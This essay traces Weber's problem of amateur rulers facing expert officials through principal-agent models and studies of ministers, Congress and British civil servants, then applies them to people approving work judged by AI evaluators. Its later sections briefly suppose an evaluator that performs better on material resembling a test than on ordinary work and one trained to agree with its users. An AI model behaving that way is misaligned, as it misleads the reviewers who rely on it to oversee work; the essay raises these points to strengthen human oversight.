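# Political masters and expert officials, and how to keep the formal decision-maker in charge when the expert is an AI evaluator

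## Weber's claim about political masters and expert officials

Political control of the bureaucracy is the problem of how people who hold the right to decide, such as ministers, members of parliament or presidents, can direct officials who know far more than they do about the matter. Its best-known statement comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who held that whoever formally rules a modern administration is an amateur compared with its professional officials. Economists and political scientists have since turned parts of his argument into formal models, and governments have tried many ways to put the ruler back in charge. The problem now also arises when people rely on an AI system's evaluation to approve or reject reports, computer programs and other work that they cannot check themselves.

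Weber made the claim in the chapter on bureaucracy of his unfinished treatise *Economy and Society*. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) dates the chapter to 1910–1914 and notes that Weber never revised it; his widow, Marianne Weber, published it. By a bureaucracy he meant any organisation in which salaried, full-time specialists work in a fixed hierarchy, each within a defined area of responsibility, following general rules and keeping written files. Armies, churches, large companies and mass political parties could all fit this description. Weber called it an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided construct against which a researcher compares real cases. Sager and Rosser stress that he offered it neither as a portrait of any actual administration nor as a recommendation, though later writers have often mistaken it for one or the other. When Weber writes of the power of a "fully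 developed" bureaucracy, he is describing a tendency in its pure form, and researchers must investigate how far a particular ministry shows it.

### The dilettante and the expert

Rulers took on trained officials because trained officials did the work better. Weber compared their advantage over older kinds of administration to that of machine production over handwork, because they were faster and more exact, they knew the files, and their work continued when individuals left. A local notable who ran public business as an unpaid sideline could not keep up once the tasks became complicated. But the ruler lacks the officials' training and daily practice. In Roth and Wittich's translation of *Economy and Society* (1968), Weber writes that the political master always finds himself "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert".

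He applies this to many kinds of master: a people that can propose laws, hold referendums and remove officials; a parliament, aristocratic or democratic, that can pass a vote of no confidence; an aristocratic council that chooses its own members; an elected president; and a hereditary monarch, absolute or constitutional. Several of these have formidable powers on paper. But the right to dismiss or overrule an official is useful only to someone who can tell when the official is wrong, and having the right does not provide that knowledge.

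Beetham (1974), in *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics*, draws on Weber's political writings to show where the officials' advantage comes from. Weber distinguished technical knowledge, broadly defined, which people gain through specialised training, from "official knowledge", the concrete information about cases and numbers that only those inside the administration receive. A ruler without legal training can hire his own lawyer, but he cannot so easily hire someone who has read the department's files.

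Weber used electoral reform as an example. Prussians and Russians repeatedly debated voting rights in his time, and only the officials had the census statistics. They could therefore draft reforms that would produce the parliament they wanted and present them as the result of objective calculation. The Prussian statistical bureau became highly skilled at this, and used it to keep Social Democrats out of the Prussian parliament and to hold down the numbers of the Centre Party and the left liberals. Officials had the same advantage in trade policy because only they had the production figures. They can exert this influence without disobeying an order, since the politician accepts or rejects a proposal based on figures he cannot recalculate. Senior officials very rarely defy ministers openly in modern democracies, so this quieter influence matters most.

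Officials' superior knowledge does harm mainly when they want different things from their masters, and Weber thought they did. In Beetham's account, he saw officials as a group with interests of their own, including more posts, wider powers and a weaker parliament. Their professional code of honour included the conviction that they stood above party and saw the national interest more clearly than elected politicians could. Weber was suspicious of that conviction because Prussian officials came almost entirely from conservative social groups, and their idea of what the state needed was reliably conservative too. They protected their advantage in knowledge by treating what they knew as an official secret.

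Weber drew much of this from Germany and Russia. Beetham points out that both were to some extent special cases, since neither had effective political control over officials. Weber regarded them as severe examples of a general condition, but evidence from Germany and Russia cannot establish that the condition exists in other countries. His view also allows that politicians in some other administrations may do a good deal better.

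### Frederick the Great and the serfs

Weber gives the example of Frederick the Great, king of Prussia from 1740 to 1786. Serfdom bound peasants to an estate and required them to give its lord labour and dues. Weber says Frederick issued angry decrees to abolish it, but they came to nothing because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. An absolute monarch was therefore, in a certain sense, more helpless before the experts than any other head of state.

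On 23 May 1763 Frederick did order, from Kolberg, that all serfdom in royal, noble and town villages should end at once, by kindness if possible and by force if necessary. But according to Mehring's *Absolutism and Revolution in Germany*, the landowners stopped him. The Estates of Lower Pomerania, who spoke for the landed nobility, met on 29 June and sent the king a memorandum warning that the countryside would empty and soldiers would desert. Mehring, a Marxist historian with little sympathy for either side, thought the threat silly, but the king backed down because the nobles ran his army and served as judges. In this account, Frederick depended on the nobles' cooperation, and nobody had hidden anything from him.

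An earlier episode fits Weber's explanation better. In the Prignitz, a district of Brandenburg, nobles had been absorbing peasant farms into their own estates in defiance of existing edicts. In his *Memorandum to the Administration of Electoral Brandenburg on the Landlord-Peasant Relationship* (1755), Frederick II rebuked his provincial administration, whose job was to keep him informed, for neither stopping the practice nor reporting it. He added that some of the local councillors had themselves robbed the peasants and shifted their own haulage duties on to others. Frederick had learned of the abuse from reports that reached him by another route. Once he knew, he could act, and he ordered the administration to resettle the farms with peasants on proper contracts and to dismiss the guilty councillors after a short inquiry. The memorandum's modern editors call his success in such efforts "real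 but limited".

Mehring reports that two weeks before his death Frederick was still asking his senior official in Königsberg whether the peasants on his own land, the royal domains, could go free. No noble owner stood in the way there, so the failure to free them looks more like the kind Weber had in mind, although the tenants who leased the domains had their own reasons for wanting compulsory labour. *The Prussian October Edict of 1807* ended serfdom throughout the kingdom from Martinmas (11 November) 1810, forty-seven years after the order from Kolberg.

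Weber's one-sentence version therefore treats two obstacles as one: the king's ignorance of what was going on and his dependence on people with power of their own. Better information helped Frederick in the Prignitz, but it would not have swayed the Pomeranian nobles. The Prignitz affair is therefore better evidence for Weber's claim than the Kolberg decree, though the decree is the more dramatic story.

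### Why the absolute monarch is weaker

Weber argues that an absolute monarch, despite his unlimited formal power, has less control over expert officials than a constitutional king does. His explanation is that the absolute monarch learns about his administration only from the administration itself. Under a constitution, criticism of officials is at least partly public, and a king who agrees with some important section of society can use that criticism to keep the experts in check.

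Weber's other example, in *From Max Weber* (1946, translated by Gerth and Mills), is the Russian tsar. The ministries directly under him fought one another, and each bombarded the others with long memoranda. The tsar could make nothing of these, and he seldom achieved anything lasting that displeased his officials. He had plenty of documents and conflicting advice but no means of judging between his advisers.

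Weber did not think that a constitution alone was enough to give a monarch control over officials. A constitution concentrates the administration under a prime minister, and everything must pass through him before it reaches the monarch, which leaves the monarch largely under his tutelage. Wilhelm II fought this arrangement in his conflict with Bismarck but soon had to give up. A constitutional king without support in parliament is as powerless against officials as any autocrat. On Weber's reasoning, people outside the administration help a ruler when they are able and willing to contradict it.

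Weber is scathing about a ruler without such people. As Beetham relates, officials "spoon-feed" him decisions, and when he asserts himself, they either ignore him or have to put up with an arbitrary and unsystematic intervention. These outbursts satisfy his vanity and look like power from outside, but he is a screen behind which the officials rule without having to answer for it. Likewise, anyone whose job is to sign off on decisions is still held responsible for them, even if they cannot exercise their formal power.

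### The limits Weber set on his claim

Weber argued that being needed does not by itself make officials powerful. The modern state could not function without its millions of officials, but slaves were also indispensable to ancient economies that ran on their labour, and they did not rule. He was arguing with socialists who expected the working class to gain power because industry depended on it. In a letter of November 1906 to the sociologist Robert Michels, which Roth and Wittich quote in a note, he called the idea a dangerous illusion.

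This is slightly at odds with his statement, in the same passage, that the power of a fully developed bureaucracy is normally "overtowering". The two can be reconciled if officials' power comes from knowing things the master does not. Slaves did necessary work, but their owners did not depend on them to find out what orders to give. Mehring's Pomeranian nobles suggest, though, that indispensable people can have power if, unlike slaves, they can organise and withhold their services. The nobles were indispensable to Frederick, had an assembly through which they could act together, and got their way.

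In the bureaucracy chapter Weber also said that states everywhere were becoming more bureaucratic, but that whether officials were gaining power within them "must here remain an open question", as Gerth and Mills translate it. He thought general reasoning could not settle it. Elsewhere he was less guarded, and in a remark that Beetham quotes he said that the dictatorship of the official, rather than that of the worker, was advancing, at least for the present. He also observed that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army need only replace the people at the top, and the rest carry on. When Bismarck left office, he was surprised that the ministers he had trained to depend on him went on running their departments undismayed. Officials who serve a new master so smoothly may have a great deal of influence over his decisions, but they are still an instrument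 of whoever controls the bureaucracy.

Weber allowed one exception to officials' superior knowledge. Businessmen know their own field better than the officials who regulate it, because a miscalculation can put a firm out of business, while an error in official statistics has no direct consequences for the official responsible. In economic matters the state is the dilettante, and its measures often fail as a result.

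At various points in the chapter, Weber mentions countermeasures he had noticed: bringing in outside experts, economic interest groups or lay representatives; setting up elected assemblies and occupational associations; surrounding the ruler with councils whose members check one another, or with a personal cabinet; parliamentary inquiry; public criticism; regular contact with the heads of departments; and replacing inconvenient officials. He did not claim that they would work. For example, he expected that calling in interest groups as advisers would further increase the power of officials, because it let them draw on the practical experience of business.

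### Principals, agents and two kinds of authority

Later writers restated Weber's problem in terms borrowed from economics. A principal is the person or body with the right to decide, such as a minister, a legislature, a company executive or a human reviewer. An agent is the person or system that gathers information and proposes or evaluates a decision on the principal's behalf, such as an official, an adviser or, more recently, an AI system. "Decision-maker" and "expert" are plainer names for these roles.

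Information asymmetry means that the expert knows things relevant to the decision that the decision-maker does not. It causes trouble when the two would choose differently even if both knew everything. Principal-agent models usually assume both the knowledge gap and the conflict of aims, and critics have asked how often the two occur together. A health minister who practised medicine for twenty years may know more about a clinical question than the official advising her, and an official may want exactly what his minister wants. Weber took both conditions for granted because he was looking at Prussia.

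The remaining two terms, formal and real authority, come from the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide, including the right to overrule the expert. Real authority is effective control over what is decided. Weber's monarch, who depends on his officials for information, has all of the formal authority but very little real authority. Aghion and Tirole trace real authority to who holds the information, and they list an overloaded superior and an urgent decision among the factors that affect how much of it a subordinate has.

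### The minister and the reviewer

A minister receives a ten-page submission, the paper in which officials ask for a decision, at six in the evening. It describes the problem, sets out three options, recommends one and ends with a space for her signature. Officials spent several months gathering cost estimates, legal advice and letters from the firms affected, and they dropped a few options before she heard of them. She has other papers to read tonight, and the officials need her answer by ten the next morning because a legal deadline expires at noon.

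Nobody in the department would deny her right to sign, refuse or send back a question. Whether she has real authority depends on what she knows about the subject beyond the ten pages, or can find out by morning. She is overloaded and short of time, two of the conditions on Aghion and Tirole's list, so the officials who wrote the paper probably have more control over the outcome than she does. This is harmless if they have weighed the matter as she would have, because she then signs the decision she would have reached after months of study. But the submission would look much the same to her if they had not.

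An AI evaluator puts the people who rely on it in a similar position. The term covers any AI system that critiques, scores, summarises or judges work that a human must then approve or reject. A person or another AI system produces work that is too long or too hard for the approver to check in the time available. The organisation then gives the work to the evaluator with instructions on what to look for, and sometimes with background documents or tools, such as a way to run a program and see the results. The evaluator returns something much shorter, which may be a list of faults, a score, a summary, a recommendation or a mixture of these. The approver reads this, perhaps looks up a few of the passages it mentions, and approves or rejects the work in his or her own name.

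The human approver decides about the work after reading mostly the evaluation. If the evaluator misses a fault, the approver will find it only by reading the right part of the original. If the evaluator reports a nonexistent fault, the approver needs enough knowledge to recognize the mistake, or will send back good work. A score alone is the least useful to the approver because it contains no claim to check. A critique that names a line and explains what is wrong with it is easier to test, but it gives no information about the other lines.

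In software development, for example, many teams require a second person to approve each change to their shared program. Suppose a reviewer must decide whether to approve a change of twelve thousand lines, across three hundred files, to a system that handles customers' payments. An AI coding system wrote most of it. Reading the change properly would take her more than a week, and her team wants to release it tomorrow. An AI evaluator returns a single page with a summary of the change, four minor problems, a note that the automated tests pass, and a recommendation to approve. She reads the page, opens two of the files, finds nothing wrong and approves the change.

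If the new code later charges thousands of customers twice, her name will be on the approval. She had the right to reject the change or delay the release, just as the minister had the right to refuse the submission. But one page and two files out of three hundred gave her very little basis for using that right.

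## Working out who really decides

A minister's signature on a submission doesn't show whether she decided the matter or only let her officials' choice through. Aghion and Tirole built a model that separates the two cases. They acknowledge drawing on Weber, and add a calculation of how much a sensible decision-maker will bother to find out, given how good her adviser is.

### How much a principal should learn

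In the model, a principal and an agent can carry out at most one of three or more projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. The principal's favourite would bring her a profit of B. The agent has a different favourite, perhaps because it is less work or would help his career. At least one project is so bad for the principal, and at least one so bad for the agent, that neither would choose blindly.

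The principal and the agent can each investigate the projects. The principal learns everything about them with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the agent, with probability e. Studying harder raises the probability, but each further increase takes more effort than the one before.

If the principal has found out what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite without needing the agent's advice. If only the agent has found out, he recommends his own favourite. She accepts it because it is worth something to her on average, whereas a project picked at random might ruin her. She is rubber-stamping his proposal because she knows too little to choose better. If neither has found out, they do nothing.

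Rubber-stamping serves her better the higher the congruence, α, which is above 0 and at most 1. On average, the agent's favourite project is worth αB to her. In the simplest version, only two projects matter. One is worth B to her and the other is worth nothing to her, and α is the chance that she and the agent favour the same one.

Before paying for what she learns, the principal can therefore expect

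EB + (1 − E)eαB

Here EB is what she gets by choosing for herself, and (1 − E)eαB is what she gets by approving the agent's choices. If she learns a little more, she gains B in some cases where she would otherwise have relied on him, but loses the eαB his advice would have brought her. She therefore keeps learning until the net gain, (1 − αe)B, no longer outweighs the extra effort. The better informed the agent is, and the closer his wishes are to hers, the sooner she stops.

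If learning costs the principal BE²/2, her marginal cost is BE and, taking e as given, she stops at E = 1 − αe. With a middling agent, who finds out nine times in ten (e = 0.9) and has a congruence of 0.6 (α = 0.6), she chooses E = 0.46. In a hundred cases, she decides 46 herself, approves about 49 of the agent's proposals and does nothing in the other five. She therefore makes about 49% of the decisions taken, and her payoff before learning costs is 0.75B.

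With a much better adviser (e = 0.99 and α = 0.95), she cuts E to 0.06 and makes only about 6% of the decisions taken, yet her payoff before learning costs rises to 0.94B. If she had kept studying as hard as before, that payoff would have been slightly higher, at 0.97B, but the studying would have cost her 0.11B instead of almost nothing. Another cost curve would give other percentages, but a better adviser would still lead her to learn less.

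In the model she is right to stop, because she values control only for the projects it gets her. But a minister who must defend a decision in parliament might reasonably put some effort into understanding it, and so might a reviewer who will have to repair the code later.

The agent also gains less from investigating if the principal is likely to overrule him, so he investigates more when she investigates less. In Aghion and Tirole's view, a principal who wants a subordinate to show more initiative therefore has to give up some control.

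The principal's results improved as her share of the decisions fell, so she cannot tell from them that she has almost stopped deciding. She would also struggle to notice if the adviser later got worse. Suppose the second adviser's congruence drops from 0.95 to 0.6 without her knowledge, and she studies as little as before. In a thousand cases, she will catch about 24 of the recommendations she would not have chosen and approve the other 370 or so. Before the drop, she would have caught about three. A minister who signs a hundred submissions a year would overrule about two of them, up from about one every three years, and could easily put the change down to chance. Her payoff would have fallen from 0.94B to 0.62B, but she would know this only if she could measure how each decision turned out. That is hard for most policies, and for program faults that take months to show.

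### What a veto can still do

In the basic model, an uninformed principal gets nothing from her right to refuse, because even a project that only the agent likes is no worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole describe an exception in a footnote. Suppose there are three serious projects, one of which would leave her worse off than doing nothing, and she does not know which. If the agent has evidence she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. She then approves whichever of the other two he chooses.

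She can do this without understanding the subject. The minister could refuse to sign without written advice from the government's lawyers that the recommended option is lawful. The reviewer could refuse to approve the payments change until she can run a test herself that submits the same payment twice and see that the customer is charged only once. Each would rule out one kind of disaster without learning whether a better option existed. But she has to be able to check the evidence. An assurance in the submission that officials have considered the legal risks is very weak evidence, because officials who had not considered them could write the same thing.

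The threat to refuse also has to be believable. The minister's legal deadline is noon, so by mid-morning a refusal may do more harm than any of the three options, and her officials know it. She would have more leverage if she set the condition weeks earlier.

### A checklist for real authority

Aghion and Tirole name six conditions that can increase a subordinate's real authority while the superior keeps the formal right to decide: overload, urgency, lenient rules, reputation, performance measurement and having several superiors.

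Overload alone can greatly reduce a principal's share of decisions. If the principal in the first example supervises five such advisers instead of one, and the effort her learning takes depends on the total she does, E falls from 0.46 to 0.09 for each of them. She then makes about 10% of the decisions taken, although none of the advisers has changed. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firms always overload their managers to some extent, because subordinates can trust a busy superior not to interfere. They could not trust a superior who only promised to spend the time playing golf, because she could skip the golf and interfere.

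When a decision is urgent, it makes sense to stop checking sooner. In their model of an urgent decision, the principal starts investigating when the proposal arrives, and every hour of checking delays the benefits. If she ignores interest, she should sign without checking whenever α/(1 − α) is at least hT, where h is her initial chance per hour of discovering the best option and T is the number of hours before the decision loses its value. If h is 0.1 and T is ten hours, she should sign at once if congruence (α) is 0.5 or more. If the decision keeps its value for a hundred hours, the threshold rises to about 0.91.

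This gives an agent a motive to send a self-serving proposal late. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that a superior who understood this would check late proposals most closely. They also observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the document is finished usually have to accept it. The minister and the reviewer are in the same position.

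Aghion and Tirole mention lenient rules in their abstract but never model them. They presumably mean rules that let a subordinate decide many things without asking or make it hard for the superior to intervene.

Reputation works differently, because the superior deliberately holds back. To encourage her subordinates, she overrules them only on matters important to her. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since she knows what she is letting through.

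When a firm can measure an agent's results, it can pay him for them. He then works harder, his superior checks his work less, and his real authority grows. At General Electric in the 1980s, headquarters left the long-established businesses to run on budgets and bonuses, but involved itself closely in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good incentives were harder to design. An AI evaluator doesn't earn bonuses, but reliable measures of its results would still give the reviewer a reason to read less of its work.

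Having several superiors can strengthen or weaken control over an agent. Partners who share the profits may each leave the checking to the others. Superiors who want different things may each have more reason to check the agent's work themselves, but a clever agent may play them off against one another.

The questions below apply these conditions to the minister and the reviewer.

| Condition | Question | The minister | The reviewer |
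|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | How much else needs her attention? | She has other papers to read the same evening | Reading this change properly would take more than a week |
| Urgency | What would another day of checking cost? | She would miss a legal deadline | The release would be a day late |
| Lenient rules | What can the expert settle without asking her? | Officials may drop options before she hears of them | The evaluator may recommend approval without listing what it left unchecked |
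| Reputation | Which approvals did she disagree with and let through on purpose? | If she cannot name any, her restraint is probably ignorance | The same applies |
| Performance measurement | Do measured results take the place of looking? | Few policies give clear results before she changes jobs | The automated tests pass, but they catch only faults that somebody thought to test for |
| Several superiors | Who else approves, and what do they read? | The finance ministry may have studied the costs or may be relying on her | A second approver may open other files or may be relying on her |

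The reviewer has the easier remedy of the two, because her deadline is only her team's preference. She could postpone the release, or ask for the change in smaller pieces and read the ones that affect customers' money.

Aghion and Tirole also suggest more direct ways to measure real authority, though they warn that these need care. An investigator can use questionnaires, look at who benefited from past decisions, count how often the principal overruled the agent, or find out whose favour people in the organisation seek. A count of overrulings is misleading if agents hold back proposals they expect to fail. A low count could also mean either that the adviser is excellent or that nobody reads the adviser's work. Whom people try to please may be more revealing. If firms that want a rule changed take their case to a middle-ranking official and ignore the minister, they presumably know that the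 official decides. Similarly, if programmers write their changes to satisfy the AI evaluator and no longer think about what the reviewer will say, they have presumably concluded that the evaluator decides.

### Does delegation amount to abdication?

Delegation amounts to abdication if the people who handed over the work can no longer influence how the experts do it. By that standard, the principal with the excellent adviser has not abdicated, as long as she would notice if he changed and could respond. Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether legislatures can do this.

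In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen concluded that most government bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit the bodies that fund them. Miller and Moe called the book the most influential work behind the view that bureaucracy is a root cause of overextended government. Friedman rejects the argument in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, but explains the mechanism it proposes. The bureau knows what its work costs but the legislature does not, so the bureau finds the largest programme the legislature would just be willing to pay for and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

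For example, suppose legislators value the first coastguard patrol of the year at 100 and each further one at 1 less, while every patrol costs 60. They would want about forty patrols, worth some 800 more than they cost. A bureau that wants the largest possible budget will offer about eighty, which are worth roughly the 4,800 they cost. If the legislators believe the bureau's figures for smaller programmes, they will approve the budget every year and gain nothing from the service.

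A budget-maximising bureau would expand by a larger percentage than its costs fell. For example, a 10% fall in the cost of a patrol would raise the number of patrols by 15%. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), which describes its tests of the theory as the first direct ones, checked this kind of prediction, and another about the public sector's demand for labour, against existing research on government activity. The research supported neither. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), Niskanen later changed the emphasis of his theory. In the later version, an official cannot take the bureau's spare money home as income, so he uses it to make his job easier and hides it from the legislature. How much he gets depends on bargaining with the legislature, which therefore still has a say, though it may be badly informed.

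A study of the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, reached the opposite conclusion. Weingast and Moran published the full study as *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983). Their shorter account for general readers, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, begins with the evidence usually cited for agencies' independence: Congress seldom held hearings on them, gave their budgets and appointments only a cursory look, and often knew little about what they did. They argue that the same evidence would appear if Congress were in full control, because an agency that expects committees to punish it for straying will not stray, and the committees will seldom have to punish it.

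During the 1970s the commission brought cases against oil companies and cereal makers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped the rules on children's advertising and curbed the commission's powers. Weingast and Moran thought Congress itself had changed, while most commentators thought it had finally regained control of a runaway agency. After the 1976 election, the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the commission shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Weingast and Moran measured the subcommittee's politics with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gives to legislators. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate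 fell only from 46 to 38.

They also compared these scores with the kinds of case the commission brought between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of the commission's cases fell under the Truth-in-Lending Act, one of the new consumer laws, and a smaller share fell under older laws on textile labelling and the protection of small businesses. Weingast and Moran took this as evidence of regular influence, but noted that it was the influence of a few senators, who might not represent Congress as a whole.

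Two critics objected in letters to Regulation, which had published the shorter account. Paul Chassy argued that small-business cases had declined because a particular chairman left, and consumer cases because the commission had turned to making general rules. Robert Katzmann, who had written a book about the commission, complained that the study left out the House of Representatives and everything that went on inside the agency. He added that the subcommittee's membership had changed just as business lobbying grew more sophisticated and the public began to lose faith in regulation. Weingast and Moran replied that they had never denied that officials were enterprising. Officials could propose whatever they liked, they said, but only initiatives that pleased the committees' constituents would survive.

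Terry Moe's 1987 critique went further. He wrote that the theory of congressional control "offers little more than an assertion" backed by a list of rewards and sanctions (quoted in Ban and Hill, 2025, *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*). Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of anonymous student notes that carries a warning not to rely on it, summarises his reasons. Agencies answer to the White House and others as well as to Congress. Cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly will only weaken enforcement further, and new laws are hard to pass. The president, not Congress, chooses the people who run agencies. At the Federal Trade Commission, Moe credited the change to President Nixon, who appointed two chairmen in succession to clear out political appointees and make the agency active. Many in Congress had resisted because they liked having those jobs to give away.

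The years after 1976 are better evidence than the decade before, because the subcommittee and the commission no longer wanted the same things. While they agreed, the commission would have brought much the same cases whether or not the subcommittee controlled it. The later episode suggests that Congress had not given up control, but that it needed about two years and a public fight to start enforcing its wishes. Its control therefore seems to have been less smooth than Weingast and Moran describe.

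Ban and Hill call the debate unresolved. They chose to study improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, because everyone in Congress wants to reduce them. After an agency's officials testified about them at a hearing, its rate of improper payments fell slightly in later years. The average effect was about a tenth of a percentage point, while the government's standard for success is a fall of one point in a year. Across the programmes that had to audit their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. Ban and Hill measured what a hearing adds to the threat of one, so their results don't show how much the threat achieves by itself. But the threat is unlikely to be very powerful if carrying it out has so little effect.

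A decision-maker can test for abdication by changing what she asks for and seeing whether the proposals change. A new minister can compare the submissions she receives with those her predecessor received on the same subject. The reviewer can tell the evaluator to give much more weight to double charging than to tidy code. If it returns the same four minor problems, either the code doesn't double charge or her instructions have little effect, and she can find out which by reading the code that charges customers.

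### The officials who write policy

All these arguments rest on assumptions about what the experts know and want. Page and Jenkins (2005) investigated both in *Policy bureaucracy* by interviewing 140 British civil servants who worked on policy. Most held middle-ranking posts, well below those of the senior officials usually studied. Some had helped devise the formula that divides billions of pounds among local councils, and others had recommended letting a controversial publisher take over a national newspaper.

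Their instructions were often very broad. Page (2006) says in *How Policy is Really Made* that the team working on the council grants seemed to have heard little more from ministers than that the system should be "fairer" and "more easily understandable". He considers these aims almost contradictory. Another official had to work out for himself what to cover in a white paper, the document in which a government sets out its plans. Small choices at this level can determine whether a policy works. For example, a poor definition of a dangerous dog can make a law on dangerous dogs almost useless.

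Page and Jenkins found officials seeking political direction, not trying to escape it. The officials looked in speeches, newspapers and parliamentary reports for clues to what ministers wanted. When the work could go more than one way, they asked for a "steer", an instruction that they did their best to follow but could try to change later without much embarrassment. Page and Jenkins call this "invited authority", because the officials bring the minister in. But officials could ask for a steer only after doing a good deal of work, and they often asked by presenting alternatives. Most of those interviewed acknowledged that some of these alternatives might be straw men. So even officials who sincerely wanted direction had agenda control, meaning power over which options reach the decision-maker and in what form. Many complained that they could not get their minister to engage with an issue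 at all.

Most of them were not trained specialists of the kind Weber had in mind. When interviewed, they had been in post for an average of 17 months, and 69% had not done similar work before. A superior told one official, who had never written regulations, to write them for a fairly prominent agency, and the official got help from a colleague's uncle, who was a member of parliament. Page and Jenkins call this "improvised expertise". 't Hart (2006), in his review of *Policy Bureaucracy*, prefers "process expertise", because these officials knew how to get a policy through government better than they knew its subject.

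This fits the model poorly, because the model assumes that an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. An official with orders to produce regulations will produce some even if he has learned nothing. His minister may then rubber-stamp the proposal although he knows little more than she does, and even perfect congruence between their goals will not protect her from his mistakes.

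't Hart agrees with much of this picture, partly because of his own research in Dutch ministries, but thinks it makes relations between officials and their superiors look too good to be true. The interviews lasted only twenty minutes, and Page and Jenkins did not interview the superiors, who might have told a different story. An official who manipulated a weak minister would be unlikely to admit it to a stranger in that time. The study is more convincing about vague instructions and short postings, which the officials had little reason to invent, than about their good faith.

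Page describes a different arrangement in Sweden, where ministries are smaller and the state secretary, a political appointee, sees even fairly junior officials every week. The officials he met there did not have to guess what their superiors wanted. These weekly meetings can let the state secretary learn about a proposal early enough to change it, whereas the British minister often sees it when the work is nearly finished. Page had only just begun his comparison, and Sweden was the only other country he had looked at. He said he could not tell from his interviews whether the British system was worse than others.

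## How an AI evaluator differs from an official

In principal-agent models, the expert wants something. Aghion and Tirole's agent has a favourite project, and Niskanen's bureau wants a bigger budget. An AI evaluator has no career to advance or department to enlarge, so models of conflicting wishes may seem to have little to do with it.

### The objection that an AI has no interests

An official who slants a submission usually does so because he stands to gain. The objection is that if an AI evaluator cannot gain anything, the human in charge is using an instrument that is sometimes wrong, like a faulty thermometer. People can test thermometers and throw out the bad ones without a theory of incentives.

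*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps without asking permission for each. It applies the formal vocabulary of delegation (authorised actions, reports and constraints) to these systems, but rejects the assumption that the agent has interests of its own, which the principal must align through incentives. It replaces that assumption with misalignment and behavioural drift, meaning that a system may have picked up dispositions that diverge from its instructions, even though it isn't pursuing anything for itself.

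Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that agency theory still applies despite the objection, because a system's outputs can diverge from the principal's goals through biased training data, mistakes in specifying the model or badly defined objectives. They call this divergence "technically induced rather than motivational". Congruence can therefore be low without any motive. Suppose a developer trained an evaluator on past code reviews whose writers complained mainly about untidy code. The evaluator might then report untidy code in the payments change and miss the double charge. The reviewer would receive the same page as if someone had deliberately concealed the fault.

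Wuttke and colleagues argue that six standard assumptions of agency theory all apply to AI in government. An AI system's outputs clearly affect the principal, who usually cannot observe how the system produced them. The assumption that the principal dictates the contract fits less well because, as Wuttke and colleagues concede, governments often have to accept whatever terms and tools outside vendors offer. The vendor is a company with interests in the ordinary sense, so agency theory applies to it without adjustment.

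Someone who regards the evaluator as an instrument will test it on cases with known answers, correct it, and hold people responsible for how they use it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) come close to this position in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, which treats AI as part of a bureaucracy's structure, with no moral standing of its own. They ask organisations to keep clear human lines of accountability and to ensure that people who work with a system can verify that it works correctly. Someone who regards the evaluator as an agent will also worry that its errors may be concentrated where nobody is looking, like those of an official who takes care only over papers he expects the minister to read.

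A reviewer can work out which precautions she needs without settling whether an AI evaluator wants anything. A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not a doctor is watching, but an AI evaluator may do better on material that looks like a test than on ordinary work. If it does, its test results will overstate how well it does ordinary work, and she should be as wary of it as she would be of an official who behaves better when watched.

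### Dismissal, effort and unspoken wishes

Schmitz and Bryson observe that discipline works on officials because officials respond to penalties. They value promotion, security and their own time, and they accept limits on their discretion in return for a stable career. Weingast and Moran's claim that an agency will obey a committee that seldom punishes it also depends on officials responding to penalties. The reviewer can stop using an evaluator, but that threat will not make it check the next change more carefully, so she lacks one of the main tools that ministers have. This is partly offset because the evaluator has no promotion at stake when it contradicts what it recommended last month, although its developers may have unintentionally trained it to agree with its users.

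She gains more clearly from being able to overrule an evaluator without reducing its effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an official makes less effort the more often his superior overrules him. An evaluator will process the tenth change just as it processed the first, even if she rejected its first nine recommendations, so she can read as much and disagree as often as she likes. The exception is when someone adjusts the system based on her past decisions. It may then come to recommend whatever she usually approves, and she will learn very little from its agreement.

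Officials also know much that nobody has written down for them. Baum and colleagues point out that subordinates learn a manager's broader purposes through professional training, habit and conversation. She can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. An AI system has no such professional upbringing, and a conversation may not change how it behaves next time. The British officials who had to make council grants "fairer" could search ministers' speeches for what they meant by the word. An AI evaluator given the same instruction would also apply some meaning of the word, but the minister might never learn which one.

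She therefore has to write her aims down, which takes work but lets her colleagues criticize them. They could never do that with an official's private understanding of his minister's wishes. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state that uses AI to design taxes that reduce economic inequality. Somebody has to define the goal in formal terms before the system can calculate anything, and the public can then debate the definition. They consider this the most important benefit of using AI for policy, but warn that a system designed to pursue one goal leaves out competing ones. Similarly, the AI evaluator may give no weight to anything the reviewer forgets to include in her instructions.

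### Copies, reruns and volume

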